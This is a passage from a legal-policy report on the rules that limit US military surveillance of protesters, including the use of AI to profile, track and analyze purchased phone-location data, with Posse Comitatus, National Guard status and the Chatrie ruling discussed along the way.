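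The order restrains agencies less than this suggests. Laperruque (2026), in *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense*, points out that the order has also served as the basis for programs that collected data on millions of people and treated Americans' data as incidental. The more important weakness for anyone posting about a march is that the order includes "publicly available" information among its permitted categories.

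DoD Manual 5240.01 puts the order into practice for the Pentagon's intelligence units, including the NSA, the DIA and the Army's counterintelligence agents. An analyst may collect information about a US person only if the analyst reasonably believes it is necessary for a mission assigned to the unit and it fits one of about a dozen categories similar to those in the order. Analysts must presume that anyone in the United States is a US person unless they have specific information to the contrary. An association made up mostly of Americans also counts as a US person, so a protest group usually would too.

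The unit generally has up to five years after collecting the information to decide whether it meets the standard for permanent retention. The limit is 25 years for information that a unit picks up incidentally while targeting someone abroad. These periods also start earlier under the manual. Under the rules it replaced, electronic data did not count as "collected" until someone had processed it into intelligible form. Information now counts as collected once a unit receives it, as a Pentagon oversight official explained in an article published by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command. This matters for AI because the protections apply even if no human ever reads the data.

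The requirement to use the least intrusive means does little to protect protesters, because analysts must try public sources, such as a person's posts, before they turn to informants or wiretaps.

The manual also bars intelligence units from collecting or keeping information on US persons solely to monitor activity that the First Amendment protects, or the lawful exercise of other rights. The second sentence of Slotkin's clause is nearly the same rule and also uses the word "solely". For intelligence units, that sentence would mostly turn an existing policy into a statute and extend it to people who are not US persons.

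The rule has not changed recently. In July 2026, the Department of War's official list, *DoW Manuals & Publications*, still showed the August 2016 manual with no amendments.

### The rules for everyone else

Military police, base security offices and ordinary combat units are not intelligence units, so the manual does not apply to them. They come under Directive 5200.27, which began in 1971 as Laird's response to the scandal. The current text, the Department of Defense's *Acquisition of Information Concerning Persons and Organizations* (1980), is six pages long and in places stricter than any rule intelligence units must follow.

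It begins by barring units from collecting or storing information on people outside the Department unless the information is essential to one of three missions: protecting the Department's people and property, vetting personnel, or helping civil authorities with a civil disturbance. For the first mission, it lists the only activities that justify collection. The list includes direct threats to personnel, theft of weapons, sabotage and unauthorized demonstrations on a base, but not marches on public streets outside the gate.

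Several of the prohibitions read like a description of CONUS Intel:

- Units may not acquire information about anyone solely because of lawful advocacy against government policy.
- They may not send people to watch meetings or demonstrations without approval from a senior civilian, except when a threat is immediate.
- They may not infiltrate civilian organizations or deceive them without similar approval.
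- They may not keep a computerized data bank on outsiders unless the secretary or a designated official authorizes it.

Units must also destroy what they collect within 90 days unless the law or an authorized official allows them to keep it. The directive gave the power to approve data banks and longer retention to one deputy under secretary, who could not delegate it. The post no longer exists under that name.

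The Pentagon later broke these rules. In December 2005 NBC News reported that a Pentagon threat database called TALON listed a meeting at a Quaker meeting house in Lake Worth, Florida, where activists had planned a protest against military recruiting in high schools. The entries might never have become public without a leak. In 2007 the Pentagon's inspector general found that the office running the database had not followed the 90-day rule, and the Department shut the database down that year.

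### Who checks

The Department itself is mostly responsible for catching violations. Intelligence units must report any "questionable intelligence activity", meaning conduct that may break the law, an executive order or Pentagon policy. The reports go through inspectors general and lawyers to a senior intelligence oversight official in the secretary's office, and then to a board that advises the president. The congressional intelligence committees can also investigate, but they depend heavily on what the agencies tell them. Directive 5200.27 calls for civilian control and frequent inspections but doesn't set up a comparable reporting system for other units.

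The oversight and training that support these rules have weakened somewhat since 2025. In January of that year, President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others. In September, Secretary Hegseth signed the Department of War's *Reduction of Mandatory Training Requirements to Restore Mission Focus* (2025), which ordered that training not directly linked to warfighting be consolidated, cut back or eliminated. The Department of the Army's *Amendment to Army Policy on Cybersecurity and Privacy Training Frequency* (2026) then changed how often soldiers and civilian employees must take privacy training. The surveillance rules still forbid the same things, but soldiers who don't know about the 90-day rule are unlikely to follow it.

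### Why outsiders struggle to sue

Federal courts hear a case only if the person suing has "standing", which requires a concrete injury that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Standing is hard to prove when the surveillance is secret, and the leading case is about CONUS Intel.

Arlo Tatum, who worked with conscientious objectors, and other activists sued to stop the program in 1970. The trial judge dismissed the suit and compared the Army's files to a newspaper's, according to The Harvard Crimson's *The Surveillance Scene Everyone Must Know* (1970). In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the suit could not go ahead. The activists said that the program's existence discouraged people from speaking freely, but the majority held that such a "chill" was not enough to sue over without a specific present harm or the threat of a specific future one. William Rehnquist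 cast the deciding vote. He had testified about the program to Ervin's subcommittee as a Justice Department official a year earlier.

*Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013) made these suits even harder. Lawyers, journalists and human rights workers challenged a law that lets the NSA collect foreigners' communications, because they often spoke with people the NSA was likely to target. The Court, again by five to four, held that the harm had to be "certainly impending" and that theirs was speculative. Some had spent money to avoid surveillance, such as by flying abroad to meet clients in person, but the majority said people could not create standing by paying to avoid a harm that might never happen.

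People who can prove that the government holds their data have done better in court. The appeals court that rejected the government's reading of "relevant" in 2015 let the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sue over bulk collection of phone records because a leaked court order covered the ACLU's phone company.

The Privacy Act partly avoids the problem by letting people sue over unlawful records. But a protester must first find out the record exists, and an agency can often refuse to show it. To win damages, the protester must also prove that the violation was intentional or willful and caused a financial loss. Most people in the Army's old files could not have shown a financial loss.

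### The same files, written by a model

Suppose Army offices around the country have a language model read the public posts of every group that announces a demonstration. For each organizer, the model writes a page with the person's name, city, political views and closest associates, and predicts which event they will attend next. The Army would then have a new version of the mug book, compiled without agents or photographers.

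Two of the four questions for applying the clause are easy to answer here, because the Army is using AI and is profiling people in the United States. The other two, whether it has an individualized legal basis and whether its sole purpose is to monitor protected activity, depend on why it wants the pages. The same is true under existing law.

If the Army only wants to know who opposes the government, existing rules already forbid the program. The Privacy Act bars such records on citizens and permanent residents, the manual bars intelligence units from compiling them, and the directive bars everyone else from doing so. The clause would add little beyond protecting a foreign student from an intelligence unit and covering reports about a group that don't name individuals.

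A base security office would instead cite the need to protect soldiers. Under the directive, it could use the model to look for threats and keep a record of a man who had posted one, but it could not keep records on peaceful organizers. It would need high-level approval for the data bank in any case. On this point, the directive is about as strict as the suspicion reading of the clause and stricter than the authority reading.

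The directive still allows units to gather information about people who undermine military loyalty or discipline by actively encouraging troops to disobey lawful orders. In November 2025, Slotkin and five other members of Congress released a video telling troops they could refuse illegal orders, and President Trump called it seditious. An official who shared that view might argue that any group reposting the video was encouraging disobedience. The directive separately forbids physical or electronic surveillance of elected officials, which gives Slotkin some protection that people who reposted the video do not have.

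A foreign connection would give the Army the most latitude to monitor protesters. Just Security notes that the administration has designated alleged antifa affiliates in Europe and Palestinian nonprofits as terrorist organizations, which could allow investigations of American groups with any link to them. If a member of a Detroit protest group shared a fundraising appeal from one of these organizations, a counterintelligence unit could say it was looking for the organization's supporters in the United States. The posts would be public, the unit would have a mission, and watching protected speech would not be its only purpose. The unit could then have the model profile the whole group and keep the pages for up to five years while it decided whether they mattered.

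The clause could change the outcome here if it requires suspicion of a particular person. The shared appeal might then justify a page on the member who posted it, but hardly on everyone else who came to the march. If a general counterintelligence mission is enough, the unit could continue as before.

### What a statute would add

The executive branch can rewrite all of these rules except the Privacy Act. Presidents Ford, Carter and Reagan each issued their own order on intelligence within six years. The secretary of defense needs the attorney general's approval to change the manual, but can replace Directive 5200.27 without it. In June 2026, according to Just Security, the Trump administration rescinded President Biden's memorandum on AI in national security, along with its safeguards. The replacement requires AI use to be consistent with civil liberties but gives no details on how.

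The executive can also change its rules in secret. In December 1970 the Army issued a public directive limiting surveillance of civilians and, at the same time, a classified modification that altered it "in important respects", as Baskir put it. A statute is harder to undo, because Congress has to repeal it openly. The ban on using AI solely to monitor protected activity would benefit most from being in a statute, since it would remain law even if a president deleted the same words from the manual.

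The requirement of an "individualized, articulable legal basis" would add less protection if "legal basis" means legal authority. An executive order or a Pentagon directive might then qualify, and the executive branch could loosen the statute's limits by rewriting its own rules. Congress could prevent this by requiring specific facts about the person or by listing the permitted purposes.

The clause also would do little to help anyone discover a violation. CONUS Intel became public because it needed many people, and some of them talked. Besides Pyle and O'Brien, Ervin's staff had a source still in uniform inside the Pentagon office handling the inquiry. A program built on a language model might need only a few analysts and engineers, leaving far fewer people who could report it.

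## Troops in American cities and military help to police

In 2025 President Trump sent more than 8,000 National Guard troops and Marines to six American cities, by Just Security's count. In Los Angeles, Portland and Chicago, the administration said the troops would protect immigration officers and federal buildings from protesters. In Washington, Memphis and New Orleans, it said they would help fight crime.

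These deployments put soldiers and protesters on the same streets, which gives the military an obvious reason to watch civilians. Older laws mostly govern actions such as stopping or arresting people, and are less clear about what soldiers may watch and what information they may share with the police.

### What the troops did in Los Angeles

The Los Angeles deployment has the fullest public record because California sued and the case went to trial. Immigration raids began there on 6 June 2025 and led to protests, some violent. The next day Trump took control of part of the California National Guard. The force grew to 4,000 Guard members and about 700 Marines, according to the *Opinion Granting Injunctive Relief* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

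Their stated mission was to protect federal personnel, property and functions, which the Pentagon interpreted broadly. Through mid-July, troops accompanied about 75% of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) operations in the area. More than 300 troops supported about 200 federal agents at a marijuana farm over 140 miles from downtown, though there was no specific threat at the farm.

Judge Charles Breyer's findings mostly concern roadblocks, perimeters and crowd control, but they include a 10 June email about surveillance. In it, an Army representative told federal agencies to write "detect, monitor, and report" instead of "surveillance" when requesting troops, and said the troops could do only what the agencies could describe as protection. The advice was probably a response to a Pentagon instruction that generally bars troops from surveilling people on behalf of the police. The new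 wording would not avoid Senator Slotkin's surveillance clause, because "monitoring" is the first of the clause's four verbs.

The best-documented drones over the Los Angeles protests were Predators flown by Customs and Border Protection, a civilian agency, which confirmed that it was using them to support ICE and other agencies. But in June 2020 the Air National Guard flew military reconnaissance planes over demonstrations in Minneapolis, Washington, Phoenix and a suburb of Sacramento. The Air Force's inspector general found that the crews had not collected information on individuals, but that the flights had lacked proper approval.

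### The Posse Comitatus Act

A *posse comitatus* is a group of people a sheriff summons to help enforce the law. The Posse Comitatus Act, 18 U.S.C. 1385, makes it a crime to use the armed forces as one "or otherwise to execute the laws", unless the Constitution or an act of Congress expressly allows it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Congress passed the Act in 1878. Federal troops had guarded polling places in the South so that newly freed Black men could vote, and Southern Democrats wanted the troops removed.

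The Act does not define "execute the laws". Courts have generally found a violation when the military uses compulsory power over civilians, takes a direct and active part in law enforcement, or pervades the work of the civilian authorities. A soldier who blocks a road for a drug raid is using compulsory power. These tests are harder to apply to a soldier who only gathers information, and two cases show how much the circumstances matter.

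In *United States v. Hartley* (1986), the Air Force told civilian authorities about an unidentified aircraft entering the country. A federal appeals court found no violation, since the Air Force had only passed on information. In *United States v. Dreyer* (2015), a Navy investigator used software to look for child pornography on computers across Washington State, whether or not their owners had any connection to the military. He found some on a civilian's computer and gave the evidence to the local police. The appeals court held that this violated the Act but let prosecutors use the evidence.

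*Dreyer* is probably the closest precedent for AI surveillance, because the investigator used a program to scan the computers of a whole population and gave the police a suspect. The case suggests that existing law already forbids some of what the clause would ban. But the violation depended on the Navy doing police work. If the investigator had scanned the same computers for threats to a naval base and kept the results, the Posse Comitatus Act would have been much less of an obstacle.

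### The Insurrection Act exception

The main exception is the Insurrection Act, 10 U.S.C. 251 to 255. A president may use troops to suppress an insurrection when a state asks for help. He may also act without a request if he considers that unlawful obstruction or rebellion makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or if violence deprives people of their constitutional rights and the state cannot or will not protect them. President George H. W. Bush used the Act at the governor's request during the 1992 Los Angeles riots. Trump did not invoke it for Los Angeles in 2025.

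If a president invoked the Insurrection Act, soldiers could lawfully make arrests, and the Posse Comitatus Act would no longer prevent them from gathering evidence for the police. The surveillance clause contains no exception for an insurrection, so its limits on AI would presumably stay in force. The government would argue that the president's proclamation was the "legal basis". That argument works if general authority is enough, but a proclamation covering a whole city gives no reason to suspect anyone in particular.

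The Pentagon has already made a similar argument. Its training slides for Los Angeles listed twelve police functions that the Posse Comitatus Act forbids. But instructors told the troops that four of them, including crowd control, were allowed under a "constitutional exception" based on the president's inherent power to protect federal property and personnel. That instruction came from the top of the Department. The Department's lawyers also argued at trial that it could send troops preventively, without any actual threat. Lawyers willing to find an exception that broad could easily identify a "legal basis" for monitoring a crowd.

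### Where the lawsuits stand

JURIST's *Federal judge orders Trump to end California National Guard federalization* (2025) explains that California's case, *Newsom v. Trump*, involves two separate questions. The first is whether Trump could lawfully take control of the state's Guard, and the second is whether the troops then did police work that the Posse Comitatus Act forbids.

The administration has mostly lost disputes over control of the Guard. Trump relied on 10 U.S.C. 12406, which lets a president call up the Guard during an invasion or rebellion, or when he is "unable with the regular forces" to execute the laws. He used it to send about 500 Guard members from Illinois and Texas to Chicago (ACLU of Illinois, 2025). In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court majority concluded that "regular forces" probably means the military. The Posse Comitatus Act usually stops the military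 from executing the laws, so the statute would apply only in exceptional cases. The Court refused to let the Chicago deployment go ahead while the case continued.

The California deployment had also ended by then. On 23 October 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled that Trump's original order was probably illegal. *Ninth Circuit Rules Trump Illegally Federalized National Guard in Los Angeles* (Somin, 2026) points out that the decision has little immediate effect because the troops are gone. But it establishes that courts can review such orders and owe the president only limited deference. A judge permanently barred the Portland deployment in November 2025, and the government appealed.

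The limits on police work by troops are less settled. Breyer ruled in September 2025 that the Pentagon had willfully violated the Posse Comitatus Act. He barred it from using troops in California for activities that include collecting evidence and acting as informants. The Ninth Circuit temporarily paused the order that month, according to the California Attorney General's Office, and the appeal was still pending in December.

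None of these rulings would stop a president from sending regular soldiers to guard a federal building. In a separate opinion in the Illinois case, Justice Brett Kavanaugh noted that the majority's opinion did not affect the president's long-asserted power to do so. He thought the decision could lead presidents to use regular troops more and the Guard less. The clause would certainly cover regular troops.

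The California case also suggests a way around the standing problem that defeated the activists who sued over the Army's files. Breyer let California sue because policing is traditionally a state's job and the troops had intruded on it. He also issued an order even though the Posse Comitatus Act, like Slotkin's bill, doesn't expressly give anyone the right to sue. A state might try the same approach against military AI surveillance, but it would have to show that the military was doing police work. Breyer rejected claims based on "tensions" and "fear" as too vague.

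### Information, equipment and direct participation

In 1981 Congress passed a set of rules on military help to the police, largely because it wanted the armed forces to do more against drug smuggling. They are now 10 U.S.C. 271 to 275:

- **Information (271).** The Pentagon may give police any information it collects "during the normal course of military training or operations" that may be relevant to a violation of federal or state law. Planners must consider what the police need, as far as practicable.
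- **Equipment and training (272 and 273).** The Pentagon may lend police its equipment and facilities, teach them to use the equipment and give expert advice.
- **Operating equipment (274).** Troops may maintain equipment for the police and, in some cases, operate it. If the head of a federal law enforcement agency asks, they may carry out aerial reconnaissance for certain criminal cases, including some immigration crimes.
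- **Direct participation (275).** The Pentagon must have regulations that keep troops from taking direct part in "a search, seizure, arrest, or other similar activity", unless another law authorizes it.

The limit on sharing information depends on what counts as the "normal course" of operations. If a drone crew on a training flight happens to film a smuggler's truck, it can tell the Border Patrol. A flight whose only purpose is to film a march for ICE is harder to defend as a normal operation. But in Los Angeles, the troops' mission was to protect ICE officers, so almost anything they saw while doing it could qualify.

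None of these sections mentions AI. The provisions on sharing information and lending equipment apply only "in accordance with other applicable law", which would include the surveillance clause if Congress enacted it. The Pentagon could not then cite its power to share information as permission to use AI in a way the clause forbade.

### Why a soldier's legal status matters

A National Guard member can wear the same uniform and do the same job under three different legal arrangements:

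- **Federal service.** The president takes command, usually under Title 10 of the U.S. Code, and the Posse Comitatus Act applies. The Guard members in Los Angeles had this status. A senior Army official testified that everyone he knew of in the responsible command understood that such troops lose their police powers.
- **State-controlled service paid by Washington.** The governor stays in command under Title 32 while the federal government pays. The Posse Comitatus Act generally does not apply, so these troops can help enforce the law if state law allows it. Tennessee used this arrangement in Memphis, and Louisiana used it in New Orleans.
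- **State active duty.** The governor commands and the state pays, often after a flood or a fire. State law decides what the troops may do.

S. 4113 restricts "the Department of Defense" without defining it. The term clearly includes Guard members in federal service and almost certainly excludes those on state active duty. Troops under Title 32 are harder to classify. Federal law counts the Army National Guard as part of the Army while it is "in the service of the United States", which suggests that a unit under a governor's command is outside the Department. But in 2023 the Supreme Court held that Ohio's Guard acts as a federal agency when it employs certain civilian technicians, so a state Guard can be federal for some purposes.

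A court would probably conclude that the clause does not cover a Title 32 unit using its own software. It might decide otherwise if the unit used a Pentagon AI system on a Pentagon network, or if the National Guard Bureau, which is part of the Department, ran the analysis. It is easier to argue that the clause applies to the District of Columbia's Guard, which takes its orders from the president through the secretary of defense because the city has no governor.

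This gap is serious because a president can often choose whether troops serve under federal command or Title 32. If the clause made federal service inconvenient, the president could ask a friendly governor to send troops under Title 32, as presidents already do to avoid the Posse Comitatus Act. Congress could close the gap by adding "including the National Guard when performing duty under title 32".

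### A drone over a march

Suppose the woman in Detroit goes to another march, this time outside an immigration office. The president has put a Michigan Guard unit into federal service to protect the building. The unit flies a drone over the crowd and runs the video through an AI program that tracks each person from frame to frame, flags anyone who throws something, and records where people go afterward. The unit sends the results to ICE officers waiting nearby.

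Existing law may already forbid this. Sending ICE the location of someone it wants to arrest looks much like the conduct in *Dreyer*, and Breyer's order treated evidence collection as police work. The Fourth Amendment may matter too. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled against a Baltimore program that used planes to track people's movements across the city, though the program covered far more time and ground than one march. The Guard's lawyers would answer that the unit was protecting a building and could share whatever it saw while doing so.

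Under the clause, the unit is plainly using AI to monitor and track people in the United States. It is harder to say whether the unit has an individualized legal basis. If a man throws a piece of concrete at a guard, the unit has specific facts about him. But the program has to follow everyone to find him, and all the unit knows about the woman is that she carried a sign. If the clause requires suspicion of a particular person, it bans the program, though the unit could still use AI to follow the man once a soldier had spotted him. If general authority is enough, the order to protect the building might justify tracking the whole crowd, and the order also gives the unit a purpose other than watching protected activity.

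If Customs and Border Protection flies the drone and the Guard unit runs the program, the clause still applies because it covers data "regardless of the origin". The Posse Comitatus Act still matters, since soldiers are analyzing video for law enforcement. If a Guard unit under the governor's command flies the drone and runs its own software, the clause probably does not apply.

It matters more who runs the program. If the Guard films the march and ICE analyzes the video on its own system, the ban does not apply, because ICE is part of Homeland Security, not the Pentagon. ICE could follow the same people and keep the same results, within the limits of the Constitution and the Privacy Act. But if the drone uses AI to pick out and follow people as it films, the Guard may have broken the ban before ICE sees the video.

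The Pentagon could also lend its program to ICE. If ICE officers operate it for their own investigation, the clause probably does not apply, but if soldiers operate it for them, it does. This distinction would be rather artificial in a joint command center, where an ICE officer and a Guard analyst might sit at the same desk and the unit could try to comply by having the ICE officer run the program. A court should consider who directed the analysis and who wanted the results, but the text does not require it to.

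The legal problems also depend on who asked for the flight. If ICE has a warrant for a man who assaulted an officer and asks the Guard to find him in the crowd, the warrant is an individualized legal basis on any reading, although the unit would still have to scan other people's faces to find his. But the request makes the Posse Comitatus problem worse, because the soldiers are helping to make an arrest. If the Guard commander instead orders the flight to keep troops safe, the Posse Comitatus Act is less of a problem, but the commander has no facts about anyone in particular. The two laws would therefore limit different things, and the clause would add most where the military claims to be protecting itself.

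ICE might instead ask the Guard to find anyone in the crowd who is in the country unlawfully. The video could not show anyone's immigration status, so the request would give the unit no basis for suspecting anybody. The power to fly reconnaissance for federal agencies would not clearly cover the request either, because that power is for criminal cases and unlawful presence is often only a civil violation.

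### Would handing over the data avoid the ban?

If soldiers run the AI program before handing over the data, giving the results to ICE does not undo the violation. They can probably avoid the ban by handing over the raw video instead, because the clause restricts using AI and does not mention sharing data.

Just Security identifies Homeland Security and the Justice Department as the main agencies the administration has used against its opponents so far, and notes that ICE has used a Palantir tool to link government and commercial records. Military video could be another source for such a system. The rules on sharing information would still apply to the video, but the Privacy Act might not apply until ICE matched the faces in it to names.

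ICE might also analyze the Guard's video and send the unit a list of likely organizers. Reading a list is not obviously "using" AI, even if a model generated it. A court could reasonably treat ICE as working on the Pentagon's behalf if the unit had asked for the list, but that argument would be much weaker if ICE had sent it unprompted.

Congress could close most of this gap by barring the Pentagon from giving another agency data for AI monitoring that the Pentagon could not lawfully do itself, and from asking for the results of such monitoring. The law would still need to allow ordinary cases, such as giving the FBI security footage after a shooting on a base. The FBI would probably use AI to search the footage for the gunman, and few people would want the Army to withhold the footage for that reason.

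## Phone location and browsing data bought from brokers

The Pentagon can find out who attended a march without drones or informants by buying the locations of the marchers' phones. Data brokers sell phone locations and records of internet use for very large numbers of people, and several parts of the Pentagon have bought from them.

Resch's *Surveillance for Sale* describes two main ways that brokers get phone locations. A broker can pay an app's developer to include the broker's code, which reports the phone's location. Brokers can also collect locations by taking part in advertising auctions. When an app has space for an ad, an exchange offers the space to many possible buyers within milliseconds. The offer may include the phone's coordinates and its advertising ID, a number that identifies the phone without naming its owner. Companies in the auction can keep this information even if they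 don't buy the space.

### What the military has bought

The first evidence of military purchases came in November 2020. Cox (2020), in *How the U.S. Military Buys Location Data from Ordinary Apps*, an investigation for the technology site Motherboard, found two routes. In the first, U.S. Special Operations Command, which oversees the military's commando forces, bought licenses for Locate X, a product from the company Babel Street. A user could draw a shape on a map, see every device inside it that the company had data on, and follow one of those devices elsewhere. The Command paid about $90,600 for extra licenses for Locate X and a text-analysis product, and said it used the software to support missions overseas.

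The second route was a broker called X-Mode, whose code was in about 400 apps. One was Muslim Pro, a prayer app with more than 98 million downloads, which sent X-Mode precise locations along with the time and the name of the user's wifi network. X-Mode's customers included defense contractors, and its lawyers told the office of Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, that data from phones in the United States was reaching military customers through such contractors.

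Later accounts often merge the two routes. Just Security, for example, says Special Operations Command bought data from the prayer app. Cox didn't establish that, and he knew of no specific operation that had used this kind of data. After Cox's article appeared, Muslim Pro said it would stop sharing data with X-Mode.

The DIA gave Congress a fuller account in January 2021, saying that it was buying phone locations in bulk, including those of phones in the United States. The agency put the American locations in a separate database, which staff could search only with approval from its general counsel, its oversight office and senior leaders. It had granted permission five times in two and a half years, according to Biometric Update, which cites a report from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Even so, the agency was storing the movements of many people it had no reason to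 investigate.

In September 2022 the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2022) listed military buyers of netflow, records that show which servers a computer connected to and can often reveal the websites its user visited. The buyers, identified from public contracts, included the Army, U.S. Cyber Command, the DIA, the Naval Criminal Investigative Service and the agency that vets people for security clearances. Just Security describes a database of global internet traffic, sold to several branches of the military, that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. A Pentagon whistleblower told Wyden that the Navy's investigators were also getting some communications content, not just metadata, from a broker called Team Cymru.

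The Pentagon had already told Wyden in March 2021 that the NSA was buying internet metadata too, but that May it refused to let him make this public. It allowed him to do so nearly three years after first telling him, and only because he had blocked the nominee for NSA director, according to Wyden's (2024) letter to the director of national intelligence. The NSA confirmed in December 2023 that it bought metadata about Americans' domestic internet activity without a warrant, though not the content of private communications, according to TechSpot. Reuters' *US National Security Agency buys web browsing data without warrant, letter shows* (2024) reports the agency's defense that the data was valuable for national security and cybersecurity and that it used the data sparingly. This defense has some merit, since traffic records can show, for instance, that a hacked computer in Ohio is sending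 files to a server run by a foreign spy agency.

A Pentagon under secretary also acknowledged in a letter to Wyden that defense agencies bought location data from American phones. The Department has never disclosed how much data it buys or how many Americans the data covers. The information that has emerged in 2026 is mainly about how the Department wants to use the data, including a reported demand to analyze commercial data on Americans with Claude.

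According to a May letter published by the Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026), the Pentagon has confirmed to Congress that foreign adversaries use commercial location data to target American troops in war zones. The Pentagon therefore has a respectable reason to buy some of the data, since it could learn what an enemy can see about a base.

### From bank records to phone locations

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches, and police looking for evidence of a crime generally need a warrant. But the government can obtain some information without conducting a "search" as the Constitution defines it. In two cases from the 1970s, *United States v. Miller* and *Smith v. Maryland*, the Supreme Court held that people have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their bank records or the phone numbers they dial, because they voluntarily give that information to a company. This rule, known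 as the third-party doctrine, became much more important once phone and internet companies held a record of nearly everything their customers did.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators looking into a series of robberies had ordered phone companies to turn over records of the cell towers that Timothy Carpenter's phone had connected to. The Court held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search. It reasoned that they were far more revealing than a list of dialed numbers, and that Carpenter had not really chosen to share them, since a phone creates them automatically. The Court called its decision narrow and did not decide whether police could get records covering a shorter period without a warrant.

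The Supreme Court answered that question in *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. A man had robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, in 2019, and the police had no suspect. They got a warrant ordering Google to search its Location History records for every phone within 150 meters of the building during an hour around the robbery. Google first gave them anonymous records for 19 users, then two hours of movements for nine of those users, and finally the identities of three, including Okello Chatrie. This kind of search, called a geofence, starts with a place and works back to the people who were there. It resembles a search for everyone at a protest much more closely than the search in *Carpenter* does.

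Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five justices, held that the police had conducted a search. Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, or an average of 720 times a day, compared with 101 for Carpenter's phone. It located the phone to within about 20 meters. The government argued that two hours of movements reveal little, but Kagan answered that they can show who went to a psychiatrist or a political rally. She also rejected the argument that users give up their privacy by turning the service on, writing that people do not lose constitutional protection "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do".

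Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but his reason was that the records were Chatrie's property. Three justices dissented. Justice Samuel Alito argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his location with a company that used it for advertising, much as a bank customer shares financial records. The Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and a lower court must still determine whether the police had good enough grounds for each step.

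### Compelled data and purchased data

In both *Carpenter* and *Chatrie*, the government legally compelled a company to hand over records. Agencies that buy data say this compulsion is the decisive difference between those cases and a purchase. The DIA told Congress in 2021 that it did not read *Carpenter* as requiring a warrant for the "purchase or use of commercially available data for intelligence purposes". A broker can refuse to sell, the Fourth Amendment does not restrain private companies acting on their own, and a retailer or hedge fund might buy the same records.

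Bang and Gallagher's *Pentagon feud with Anthropic shines light on AI's role in mass surveillance* describes a 2022 intelligence report which found that agencies treated purchased data as "publicly available information". This is one of the categories of information about Americans that the Pentagon's rules allow its intelligence units to collect. A purchased record of a protester's movements can therefore fall in the same category as a newspaper article about the protest.

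Congress has left a similar gap. A 1986 law generally stops phone and internet companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it does not cover most brokers. *End-Running Warrants*, an essay in the Yale Law & Policy Review, concludes that warrantless purchases do not violate existing statutes.

Critics reply that the government learns the same things whether it buys the data or orders a company to hand it over. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology compares the practice to police paying a landlord for a spare key to search a tenant's home without a warrant. The comparison is apt in that a landlord cannot waive the tenant's rights, as the Supreme Court held in 1961, but it is weakened by the fact that landlords, unlike data brokers, don't offer copies of the key to anyone who will pay. Tokson (2024) argues in *Government Purchases of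 Private Data* that the Constitution protects much of this data, although most government bodies have concluded that buying it is a valid way around the restrictions.

Both sides can quote the Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie*. Early in the opinion, the Court refers to police intruding when they "demand" location records, which suggests that compulsion matters, but elsewhere it refers to police who "acquire" or "access" the records. The Court's main reasons also have little to do with compulsion, since a purchased location history can be just as precise and just as useful for reconstructing a person's past movements.

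The opinion compares Location History, which users can read and edit, to a personal journal. A broker's file differs because most people in it don't know it exists. But the same was true of the cell-tower records in *Carpenter*, and it is hard to argue that people willingly shared their movements with a company they had never heard of. Gorsuch's property argument may be less help to people in brokers' files, because Google had promised its users control over their records and brokers generally make no such promise.

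On balance, *Chatrie* makes it more likely that courts will treat buying detailed location histories as a search. As Resch notes, no court appears to have decided the question directly. The outcome for browsing records is even less certain, because *Chatrie* is about location. In his dissent, Alito asks whether the police will now need a warrant for someone's Google searches or Amazon purchases, and the majority does not answer.

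Even if courts ruled that buying data is a search, the Pentagon might not need a warrant. *Chatrie* describes the warrant rule as generally applying when law enforcement looks for evidence of a crime, and the DIA would say that it is gathering intelligence. In 1972 the Supreme Court required warrants for wiretaps aimed at domestic threats to national security, but it did not decide whether surveillance of foreign powers and their agents requires them too. The Pentagon would therefore have a reasonable argument for searching purchased data for a foreign spy's phone without a warrant, but a much weaker one for searching it for protesters with no foreign connection.

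Wyden has also questioned whether brokers may lawfully sell the data. In January 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, brought a case against X-Mode. According to Wyden, the FTC's position was that people must agree to the sale of their location data to "government contractors for national security purposes", and he knew of no company that warned people of such sales. He asked the director of national intelligence to have agencies stop buying data that didn't meet the FTC's standard and delete what they already had. But the FTC regulates sellers, so its cases can reduce the supply of data without forbidding the Pentagon to buy it.

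### The intelligence agencies' own framework

In 2024 the director of national intelligence issued a policy framework on commercially available information, which calls for extra protection for "sensitive" data. According to Just Security, an agency must judge whether a dataset has a "substantial" volume of information identifying Americans, or more than a trivial amount showing Americans' "pattern of life" over an extended period. A pattern of life is a person's routine, such as where they sleep, work and worship. Protections can include restricting access, requiring written justification and approval, and deleting information about US persons.

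Each agency decides what volume is substantial and which protections the data needs. The framework does not name phone-location data as sensitive. A year of phone locations for all of Detroit would surely qualify, but data from three afternoons of protest might not show anyone's pattern of life "over an extended period". The framework therefore leaves some room for the idea that short periods matter less, which the Supreme Court rejected in *Chatrie* two years later.

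The framework also applies only to the intelligence community, which does not include Special Operations Command or Cyber Command, though both have bought commercial data. The framework does not address how language models could weaken its protections. For example, an agency might delete the names from a dataset, but a model could still identify the people in it.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on AI, told Axios for *AI's mass surveillance problem* that the Department has enough policy on AI and autonomous weapons to avoid a regulatory vacuum. He saw the dispute with Anthropic as more about personalities and politics. But the framework on purchased data is only a policy, so a director of national intelligence can replace it without asking Congress.

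### Bills that would restrict the purchase

The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have barred federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it 219 to 199 in April 2024, with support from both parties. The Senate never took it up, and the bill died when that Congress ended.

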